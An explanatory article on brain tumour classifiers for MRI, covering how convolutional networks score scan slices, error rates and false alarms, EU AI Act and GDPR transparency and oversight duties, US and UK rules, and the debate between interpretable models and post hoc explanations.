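# Explaining neural networks that detect brain tumours: transparency requirements and counterfactual explanations

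## How a brain tumour classifier works and why its errors matter

A brain tumour classifier is a computer program that assigns a brain scan, or one slice of it, to a class such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Many classifiers in the research literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small learned filters over an image and combine the responses into a prediction. They can be very accurate on test images, but they output just a label and a number, so a doctor who doubts the label can only check it against the scan itself. The field of explainable AI tries to provide reasons for such predictions. One kind of explanation is the counterfactual image, a version of the scan altered just enough to change the predicted class.

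### What the scan shows

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to picture soft tissue. Radiologists usually read the result as a stack of slices, each a grey picture of one thin layer of the head. What looks bright depends on the sequence, meaning the scanner settings. McGonagle, Farrelly and Curran (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe the common sequences: T1-weighted images give anatomical detail with fluid dark, T2-weighted images show fluid bright, and FLAIR images suppress the signal from fluid around the brain so that lesions stand out. Swelling and inflammation can also look bright on FLAIR, so a bright area is not necessarily a tumour.

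A glioma is a tumour that arises from glial cells, the supporting cells of the brain. Diffuse gliomas in adults grow into the surrounding tissue without a clear edge, and the World Health Organization (WHO) grades them from 2 to 4 by aggressiveness. According to the review *The Price of Precision*, pathologists determine the grade in the laboratory by combining how the tissue looks under the microscope with genetic markers, and an IDH-mutant astrocytoma, one of the three main types, is grade 4 if it has lost both copies of a stretch of DNA called CDKN2A/B, however mild it looks.

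A program can do several tasks with the same scan. Detection determines whether a tumour is present, and segmentation marks which pixels belong to it. Grading from an image means predicting a laboratory result. These tasks need different data. *A computer-aided diagnosis system for brain tumors based on artificial intelligence algorithms* describes a detector trained on 62 glioma patients and 37 healthy people, and a separate grading model trained on 134 patients who all had gliomas. A grading model of this kind will return a grade even for a healthy brain, because it has no "healthy" category.

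### One slice through the network

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) fed brain scan slices to a network built on ResNet-50, a standard design with fifty layers. Each slice had 256 by 256 pixels and three channels, one for each of three MRI sequences, so the network received it as a block of 196,608 numbers.

A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then shifts the filter along and repeats. Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. The sum is zero over evenly grey tissue, but it is 3 × (90 − 40) = 150 where tissue of brightness 40 on the left meets tissue of brightness 90 on the right. The new grid, called a feature map, records where in the slice one pattern occurs, in this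 case a jump from dark to bright.

An activation step then sets negative sums to zero, and pooling shrinks the map, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Later filters run over these smaller maps instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of patterns. It is often hard to describe what a late filter responds to, though the usual explanation is that edges combine into rims and rims into shapes. By the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the slice has become 2,048 feature maps, each 8 by 8.

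The network averages each of those maps to a single number, multiplies the 2,048 numbers by 2,048 final weights and adds the results. For a choice between two labels, the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1, so a z of 1.2 gives 0.77. If the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, the network labels the slice "tumour". The developer can lower the threshold to miss fewer tumours, but this raises more false alarms. The formula does not guarantee that the score is an accurate probability, so a tumour may be present in more or fewer than 77 of every 100 slices that score 0.77.

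Training sets the network's weights automatically. The procedure runs labelled slices through the network, measures how far each score is from the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, and its developer can print all of them, but the printout would not explain why a scan received its score. A single weight means nothing apart from the others it combines with. The edge filter above responds to the rim of a tumour, but also to the skull and to the walls of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. The network computes the score for one slice through billions of multiplications, and it never stores a finding such as "bright mass, left frontal lobe". The arithmetic shows how the score followed from the pixels, but not whether it followed from the lesion, which is what a clinician wants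 to know.

A network may not have learned to recognise tumours, because training strengthens whatever predicts the label. This can include shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. For instance, slices from the top of the head seldom contain tumour, so a network could score fairly well by responding to how much brain is in the image. Blake and colleagues warn of another shortcut, where a network picks up the marks of a particular scanner. A later section discusses the evidence.

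### The low-grade glioma dataset

Blake and colleagues worked with a public dataset that recurs in explanation research. Buda, Saha and Mazurowski (2019) prepared it for *Association of genomic subtypes of lower-grade gliomas with shape features*, which examined whether a tumour's shape predicts its genetic subtype. The dataset covers 110 patients from five US institutions, including 45 from Henry Ford Hospital but only one from the University of North Carolina. A medical graduate with neuroradiology experience outlined the abnormality on the FLAIR slices, and a radiologist checked the outlines and corrected the wrong ones. Each patient contributed between 20 and 88 slices, for a total of 3,929. *Znet*, a study of tumour outlining, reports 1,373 slices with tumour and 2,556 without.

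Every patient in the collection has a tumour. The "no tumour" slices come from above or below the tumour in the same brains, and Blake and colleagues point out that a tumour can distort the fluid chambers even in slices that contain none of it. Tests on the collection therefore cannot measure how often a classifier would raise a false alarm on a healthy person. Some of the diagnoses may also be out of date. Buda and colleagues selected "lower-grade" tumours, grades 2 and 3, under the older rules. In 25 of the 110 patients the tumour had no IDH mutation, and the current WHO scheme classifies some such tumours as glioblastoma, grade 4, even when the tissue looks milder.

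Researchers must also keep all of a patient's slices in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring slices lie millimetres apart and look nearly alike. If slice 30 is used for training and slice 31 for testing, the network can do well by matching a brain it was trained on, and the result reveals little about how it would perform on a new patient. Buda and colleagues avoided this by dividing patients into 22 groups of five and holding out each group in turn. Such separation is not always possible. ICT&health's *AI-modellen vullen elkaar aan bij MRI-diagnostiek* (2026) reported 99.9% detection accuracy for a system from the United Arab Emirates tested on 7,023 images, but according to ICT&health's *Combinatie van AI-modellen verbetert MRI-analyse*, its developers could not guarantee that each patient's images had stayed in one set.

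On the glioma collection, Blake and colleagues' network missed 118 of 1,370 tumour slices, about 9%. Those 1,370 are nearly all the tumour slices in the collection and presumably include some that the network trained on, so the miss rate for new patients could well be higher.

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether it counts slices or patients. If the classifier misses a tumour on one slice, it may still detect it on a neighbouring one, so the patient is not necessarily missed. False alarms, however, accumulate across slices. If each slice of a healthy brain has a 4% chance of a false alarm, and one flagged slice is enough to flag the patient, the chance of no false alarm over 40 slices is 0.96 to the power of 40, or about 20%. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but errors on neighbouring slices tend to occur together, so the real chance would be higher.

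### A thousand invented patients

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a brain tumour. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of people with tumours whom it identifies, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of people without tumours whom it labels "no tumour", is 96%.

| Classifier's label | Tumour present | No tumour present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
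| "Tumour" | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| "No tumour" | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 83 alarms, 45 are right, which is 54%. Overall accuracy is 95.7%, but a program that printed "no tumour" for everybody would reach 95%. The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common tumours are. In the glioma collection, about 35% of the slices show tumour, and with the same sensitivity and specificity about 92% of the alarms would be right. A developer can therefore report 92% in good faith, and a hospital where tumours are rarer can then find that only 54% of its alarms are right.

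What happens after an alarm depends on the hospital, but *A web modular AI interface for brain tumor MRI classification* describes the usual steps. A radiologist reads the scan and may refer the patient for further imaging or a biopsy, and specialists then meet to plan treatment. Hopefully, the radiologist recognises most of the 38 false alarms. The other patients face more scans and weeks of fear, and at worst a surgeon opens the skull to take tissue from a brain without a tumour.

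The five false negatives, the patients whose tumours the classifier labelled "no tumour", face a different harm because their tumours go untreated. Grade 2 and 3 gliomas infiltrate the brain and tend to progress to a higher grade, as Buda and colleagues note, so a patient who is wrongly reassured may come back with symptoms and a tumour that is harder to treat.

Negative results are right 99.5% of the time on average, but all 917 carry the same label, so the table doesn't show which five are wrong. The scores help somewhat, because a negative at 0.48 deserves a second look sooner than one at 0.02, although a tumour unlike any in the training data may also score 0.02. A radiologist could carefully reread all 917 scans, but would then gain nothing from the classifier's negatives. To do better, the clinician needs information about the individual case, such as what in the scan kept the score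 low and what would have raised it.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

People often use these three words as if they were the same, and a product can have one of the properties without the others.

Transparency means giving users the information they need to understand a system's purpose, performance, limits and output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) published a summary of the purpose and performance of Neosoma Brain Mets when it cleared the program, which outlines tumours that have spread to the brain from cancers elsewhere. In a test on 70 patients from sites that had supplied no training data, the program found 90% of the tumours and marked 0.57 false ones per scan. This information is useful to a buyer, but a doctor can't use it to find out why the program marked a particular spot in a particular patient.

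Interpretability is a property of the model. A model is interpretable by design if a person can read the computation that produces its prediction, as with a short scoring rule based on a few measurements. ResNet-50 does not meet this definition, for the reasons above.

An explanation is an account of why a model made a prediction. An interpretable model's computation can serve as its own explanation, but explaining a CNN's prediction requires a separate procedure after training. Researchers call the result a post hoc explanation. It can be wrong about the network, so it needs to be tested.

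The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. Developers want explanations for hundreds of scans so that they can find and correct the network's shortcuts. Regulators have to judge whether a product performs as its maker claims in the patients it is meant for, and a well-run test may be more useful for that than any explanation of how the network works. A clinician has one scan and a few minutes to accept or overrule the label. Patients may want to know that software helped read their scan, how far their doctor relied on it and what happens next. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to tell patients that they are using such a system (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*), although this duty is not yet binding in 2026.

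Researchers developed most explanation methods on photographs of everyday objects, where anyone can see whether a highlighted patch shows the right object, such as a dog. Legastelois, Rafferty and colleagues (2023) compared several of these methods on brain MRI in *Challenges in Explaining Brain Tumor Detection* and argued that healthcare has different requirements, which existing methods do not meet.

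### Brain-imaging AI in clinical use in 2026

The FDA's list of AI devices included 1,039 radiology tools after its December 2025 update, according to *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026). Detecting some brain conditions is already an established use of imaging software. *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Hall, 2025) describes a product that checks CT scans for bleeding in about six seconds, and *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes research in which an algorithm helped radiologists find more brain aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries.

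Recent US clearances for brain tumour software are mostly for outlining tumours. Neosoma Brain Mets works on tumours already diagnosed, and its terms of use rule out detection for diagnosis. DeepBT Detector-Plus, which the FDA (2026) cleared in April, draws initial outlines of diagnosed tumours for radiotherapy planning. It covers three tumour types, not including glioma. In *FDA Clears Emerging AI Segmentation Module for Brain MRI*, Hall (2026) reported another outlining tool in June. In the EU, Agkatsev and colleagues name mdbrain as a product in clinical use that helps neuroradiologists distinguish and measure brain tumours, while the tumour module of a rival, icobrain, remains for research only. The "tumour or no tumour" classifier in the explanation studies thus differs considerably from what these clearances allow.

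In practice, software for outlining tumours can also be used to help detect them. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepBT Detector-Plus with two neuroradiologists who were writing diagnostic reports, a wider use than planning radiotherapy. With the software, the share of their reported lesions that were real rose from 90% to 98% for one reader and from 83% to 92% for the other. The share of tumours they found did not change. The test included only 30 cases, all with tumours and none with a glioma, and the FDA filing lists study co-author Wan-Yuo Guo as president of the company that makes the software.

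## What the law requires providers and hospitals to explain

At the end of 2026, no rule in force in the EU obliges the maker of a brain tumour classifier to show a doctor why a particular scan received its label. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require makers to supply software whose output a hospital can interpret and overrule. For medical devices, these duties begin only on 2 August 2028, and legislators may replace them before then. Patients already have a right under data protection law to learn the logic behind some automated decisions, but this right probably covers few tumour diagnoses.

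### How a tumour classifier becomes "high-risk"

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A medical system usually counts as high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's general law on medical devices.

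Software is a medical device under the MDR if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Rule 11 sets the risk class according to the harm that could follow from a decision based on the software. Software that informs diagnosis is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if a decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. A wrong label can have such consequences, so a tumour classifier probably belongs in class IIb or III. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A commercial tumour classifier therefore meets both conditions.

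In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This does not help the maker of a stand-alone classifier, because the classifier is itself the device. It might matter for a component of a larger product that only sorts a radiologist's queue, but a failure there could still endanger health by delaying the review of a patient with a tumour.

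A maker also cannot narrow a program's intended purpose through the manual alone, because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales material as well as the instructions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). If a company describes its program as an outlining tool in the manual and advertises it for finding tumours, the program has both purposes.

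The Act does not cover systems that exist solely for scientific research, so it did not require Blake and colleagues to explain their network to anyone. The law is less clear for a hospital that builds a classifier for its own patients. The MDR lets health institutions make devices for their own use without a notified body, on certain conditions, and such a classifier appears not to meet the second condition of Article 6(1). If so, that hospital's patients would have less protection under the AI Act than patients whose hospital bought a similar product.

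### What the provider must supply

The provider is the body that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply clear instructions for use, which include:

- the intended purpose, for example detecting gliomas in adults on MRI;
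- the accuracy that users can expect, and known circumstances that could lower it;
- risks to health that could arise in normal use or foreseeable misuse;
- where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output;
- when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients, and details of the input and training data;
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output;
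- the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that make the output easier to interpret.

For a tumour classifier, the instructions would have to give figures such as sensitivity and specificity and warn that these may be lower on, for example, a type of scanner missing from the training data. A hospital could then estimate how many of the classifier's alarms will be correct for its own patients. Foreseeable misuse is also a practical concern, because Hong and colleagues' radiologists used an outlining tool for diagnostic reports, and a provider can expect others to do the same.

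Article 13 is less clear about whether the provider must explain individual results. The item on explaining output applies only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a classifier without an explanation function has nothing to describe. On this reading, a radiologist can interpret a score of 0.77 once she knows the threshold and how often scans with that score contain a tumour. The opposite reading relies on the article's general standard, because a radiologist can hardly use a score appropriately if she cannot tell whether it came from a lesion or from marks left by the scanner. The wording supports either reading, and the courts have not ruled on the question because the article does not yet apply.

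The Act does not prescribe an explanation technique. A provider may offer heatmaps, counterfactual images or neither, and no article requires a network that is interpretable by design. Harmonised European standards may eventually fill in some of the detail, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. These standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council cited the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

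The notified body sees more of the provider's technical documentation than the hospital does. Under Annex IV of the Act, the provider must describe the system's general logic and main design choices in that documentation, and assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. A provider that decides against an explanation function will therefore have to justify the decision to the notified body, though the hospital may never read the justification.

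### What the people overseeing it must be able to do

Article 14 deals with human oversight, and it too is mainly a duty on the provider. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice anomalies or unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
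- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A hospital can stop a tumour classifier fairly easily by switching it off and sending every scan to the ordinary reading list. A radiologist can also override a label by writing a different report, but to do so sensibly she needs some reason to think the label is wrong. The Act does not specify where that reason should come from. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so a provider might instead train radiologists to recognise the kinds of scan on which the classifier tends to fail.

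The item on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias, so a paragraph in the manual might be enough to satisfy it formally. Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians then resist a wrong label, a question that a later section discusses.

Article 14 also allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the hospital. For example, the provider could specify that a radiologist must read every scan before seeing the label. This safeguard exists only if the hospital follows the instructions.

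### What the hospital owes

A hospital that uses a classifier is its deployer, and Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to depart from the classifier's label would therefore be a poor choice. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, for example by providing FLAIR images if the classifier needs them.

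The hospital must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if the system may endanger patients. It must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. These duties do not require the hospital to produce explanations that the provider did not build in, so a hospital that wants them will have to ask for them before buying the system.

Under Article 25, a hospital becomes a provider itself if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Retraining a classifier on local scans could be such a modification if the original provider did not foresee it in the original assessment. The hospital would then take on the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for a network it did not design. The July 2026 amendment makes this somewhat more manageable by requiring the original provider to hand over enough technical documentation to assess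 compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

Article 26 does not oblige hospitals to tell patients about a tumour classifier, although Agkatsev and colleagues suggest otherwise in their account of the Act. The article's paragraph on informing people applies to the systems in Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A medical device that is high-risk only through Article 6(1) is not on that list. National medical law may still require doctors to disclose how they reached a diagnosis.

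### What patients can demand

Article 86, often called the AI Act's right to explanation, also covers only decisions based on systems in Annex III. It entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In general, the Annex III limit prevents a patient from using the article to demand an explanation of a diagnostic device, even though a missed tumour would fit the other conditions well.

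Annex III does cover some health uses: triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and pricing health insurance. A classifier that ranks emergency patients by the urgency of their scans might count as triage, and Article 86 would then cover decisions that the hospital based on it. The amended Act expressly allows for a device that is in both categories, and requires it to go through the assessment procedure for medical devices. Article 86 does not seem to cover the ordinary case, in which a radiologist uses the classifier to help read a scheduled scan.

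Data protection law, which already applies, can also require explanations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A tumour diagnosis clearly has significant enough effects, so the harder question is whether it rests solely on automated processing.

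The decision is not solely automated if a radiologist reads every scan and treats the label as one piece of evidence, but it probably is if the hospital files the classifier's negatives without anyone looking at them. Many cases will fall between these two. EU data protection authorities hold that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a label that radiologists almost always follow might also count, but this would extend the ruling considerably, because a radiologist can look at the scan as well as the label.

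In February 2025 the Court explained, in case C-203/22, what the right requires when it does apply. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would be enough.

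As an example, the Court then said it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation. In a credit case, this could be "with an income €300 higher, you would have passed". A brain scan has no list of named facts like income, so the closest equivalent is probably a counterfactual image. It is unclear whether a court would accept one, because the judges wrote "might" and had credit scoring in mind, and because a patient may need a doctor's help to understand two nearly identical grey pictures.

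The Court did not accept trade secrecy, which companies often cite, as a general reason to refuse an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see. This could be awkward for a hospital that buys its classifier, because the hospital would usually owe the patient the explanation while the provider holds the information.

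### When the duties begin

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Information about automated decisions (GDPR, Article 15) | Usually the hospital | 25 May 2018 |
| Safety and instruction rules for medical devices (MDR) | Manufacturer | 26 May 2021 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Provider and hospital | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency and design for oversight (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
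| Use, oversight and monitoring (AI Act, Article 26) | Hospital | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by a year and softened the literacy duty, which no longer requires providers or hospitals to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Once the postponed duties apply, breaching them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

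Many classifiers will be exempt from the new requirements even after August 2028. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hospitals that use the model are also exempt. A classifier launched in July 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without the transparency required of one launched that September. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act does not define "public authorities", but the term may include public hospitals. It is also unclear when retraining counts as a significant change of design. A provider may hesitate to add an explanation function to an old product if doing so would bring the whole product under the new rules.

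The amendment gives the Commission another way to reduce the duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, specifying where the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be limited. It may limit a requirement only where a sector law such as the MDR gives equivalent or better protection, and the overall level of protection may not fall. These articles include 13 and 14 but not 26, so the hospital's duties would remain. The MDR already requires instructions, performance data and warnings about remaining risks, so the Commission could reasonably treat those parts of Article 13 as duplicates. But the MDR has no provision on interpreting an AI system's output, so it would be harder to justify removing that part of Article 13 as equivalent.

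### The dispute over separate rules for medical devices

This arrangement may not last, because the EU is also revising the MDR. The Commission proposed the revision on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the existing rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The proposal would also amend the list of laws in Annex I of the AI Act, as its full title shows (Open Legal Blog Archive, *Medical devices*, 2026). It would move medical devices from Section A of the annex to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and these do not include Articles 13, 14 and 26.

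In March 2026, Parliament voted to take medical devices, machinery and toys out of the AI Act's direct scope, as TÜV-Verband's *EU AI Act* reported that day. The compromise with the Council in May removed only machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the more limited mechanism that medical devices received instead. This mechanism became the power to limit overlapping requirements.

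The revision of the MDR reopened the question. Oliver Schenk, the member of Parliament in charge, published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a report on the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro, describes that position. The committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws, and wants the Commission to propose adapted rules for AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which would partly replace Article 26. The full Parliament was due to vote at its session of 14–17 December, and negotiations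 with the Council can begin once it adopts a position.

The industry favours one set of rules, arguing that two sets cost more and delay products without making patients safer. A manufacturer already has to manage risks, test performance and document its software under the MDR, and must then show that the same work satisfies a second law with different terms. This is hardest on smaller companies. EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules* lists uniform and coherent rules for devices with AI among the proposal's aims. Supporters can also argue that rules written for medical devices would suit a tumour classifier better than rules that also cover hiring software.

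The AI Act limits this duplication by letting a manufacturer build its AI checks into the risk and quality systems it already runs for the MDR, and the notified body assesses compliance with both laws in one procedure. The manufacturer still has to pay to meet the additional requirements. Whether that cost is worthwhile depends on whether the requirements protect patients, which nobody has been able to observe for the transparency and oversight duties because they have never applied.

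TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, has led much of the public opposition. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, from September 2026, it objects that the Commission would need new legislation to reintroduce rules already in the AI Act, and that nobody knows how much would return. It had warned in March of a regulatory vacuum lasting five to ten years, followed by a patchwork of rules for different sectors. AlgorithmWatch, ALLAI, The Future Society and other groups joined it in an open letter to the German government. After the December committee vote, TÜV-Verband repeated that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's members and two other signatories of the letter, DEKRA and BSI, earn money from testing and certification, so they have a commercial interest in keeping independent assessments. The civil-society groups do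 not share that interest, and the objection that nobody knows how much would return is sound regardless of who raises it.

The forecast of a long regulatory gap is more doubtful. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules and have them apply by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer much of the objection. Without one, the MDR could continue to require accurate instructions for a tumour classifier without requiring that anyone be able to interpret its output.

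### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the FDA regulates a tumour classifier as a medical device, however well the software explains its output. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. This gives the makers of many decision tools a strong reason to explain their output. For example, software that recommends a treatment from a patient's laboratory results may qualify if its reasoning is open to review. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, including brain MRI scans, and the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, which the agency revised in January 2026, keeps that exclusion.

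The binding US rules concern labelling and testing. For software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer, federal rules require the manufacturer to report performance tests and describe when the device may fail or perform below its expected level. These requirements resemble the parts of Article 13 on accuracy and limits. The US has no equivalent to the right in the GDPR, and no federal statute gives patients a general right to an explanation of a diagnostic label. Some states also require disclosure. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients so.

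In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also issued broader guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these non-binding principles, users should learn about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" leave the same gap as "where applicable" in the AI Act, because a manufacturer whose network has no readable logic can follow the principles by communicating everything else well.

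The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. In Great Britain, a tumour classifier falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and contain no rules specific to AI. Northern Ireland applies the EU's MDR. British and American makers that sell in the EU must still comply with the AI Act. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

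UK data protection law remains close to the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. People subject to significant decisions of this kind can obtain information about them, contest them and have a person intervene. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute recommends explaining the reasons for an individual AI decision in plain language. The ruling in C-203/22 does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

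## Choosing between an interpretable network and explanations added afterwards

A developer has to decide early whether to build a network that is interpretable by design or to train an ordinary CNN and explain its predictions afterwards. The decision is hard to reverse because making a finished CNN interpretable means redesigning, retraining and retesting it. Some researchers would do neither and rely on thorough testing alone.

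*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used explainability methods. Most of those used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap from a trained CNN. Few researchers have tried interpretable architectures.

### The argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated or secret for anyone to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she considers a rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

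Her main reason is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model completely. If it did, users could use the explanation instead of the model. So the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Even an explanation that always predicts the same answer as the network may get the reasons wrong. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a simple model based on bright areas in a scan could reproduce a tumour classifier's labels even if the classifier was responding to scanner marks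 that happened to appear alongside those areas.

This argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves separate models, which is how Rudin mostly uses the word "explanation". It is weaker against a direct test of the network. If a developer edits a bright mass out of a scan and the label changes to "no tumour", that label is the network's actual output for the edited scan, not an approximation. But the test covers one change to one scan, and may miss most of what the network responds to. Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they are hard to combine with information the model never received, such as a patient's symptoms.

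Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests that such results are possible because a limited dataset usually allows many different models of similar accuracy, and a large enough group of them probably includes one that people can understand.

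However, her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts. Brain scans are a harder case because a short rule about individual pixels would be useless. The systematic review adds little evidence on this point. Studies with explainability reported slightly better tumour outlines, with an average overlap score of 0.916 against 0.891, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of these studies also used heatmaps, and adding a heatmap to a finished network cannot change its accuracy.

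### The argument from unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite position in 2019, calling a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that offset the extra errors. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood. He argued that what matters most to patients is whether a treatment works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this argument and then disputes it.

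Medical history also gives reasons to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because theory suggested this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations were as effective.

The classifier at the invented hospital above missed five of 50 tumours. An interpretable classifier with 86% sensitivity would miss seven. To make up for this lower accuracy, its explanations would have to help doctors find two tumours that they would otherwise have missed.

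One reply, made by Grote (2023) in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that the results of a randomised drug trial carry over to new settings better than a classifier's test results do. Aspirin works in much the same way in the next hospital, but a classifier may be less accurate there because the scanner, labelling or mix of patients is different. Testing at many hospitals reduces this problem, but medical datasets are often small and privacy rules make them hard to share.

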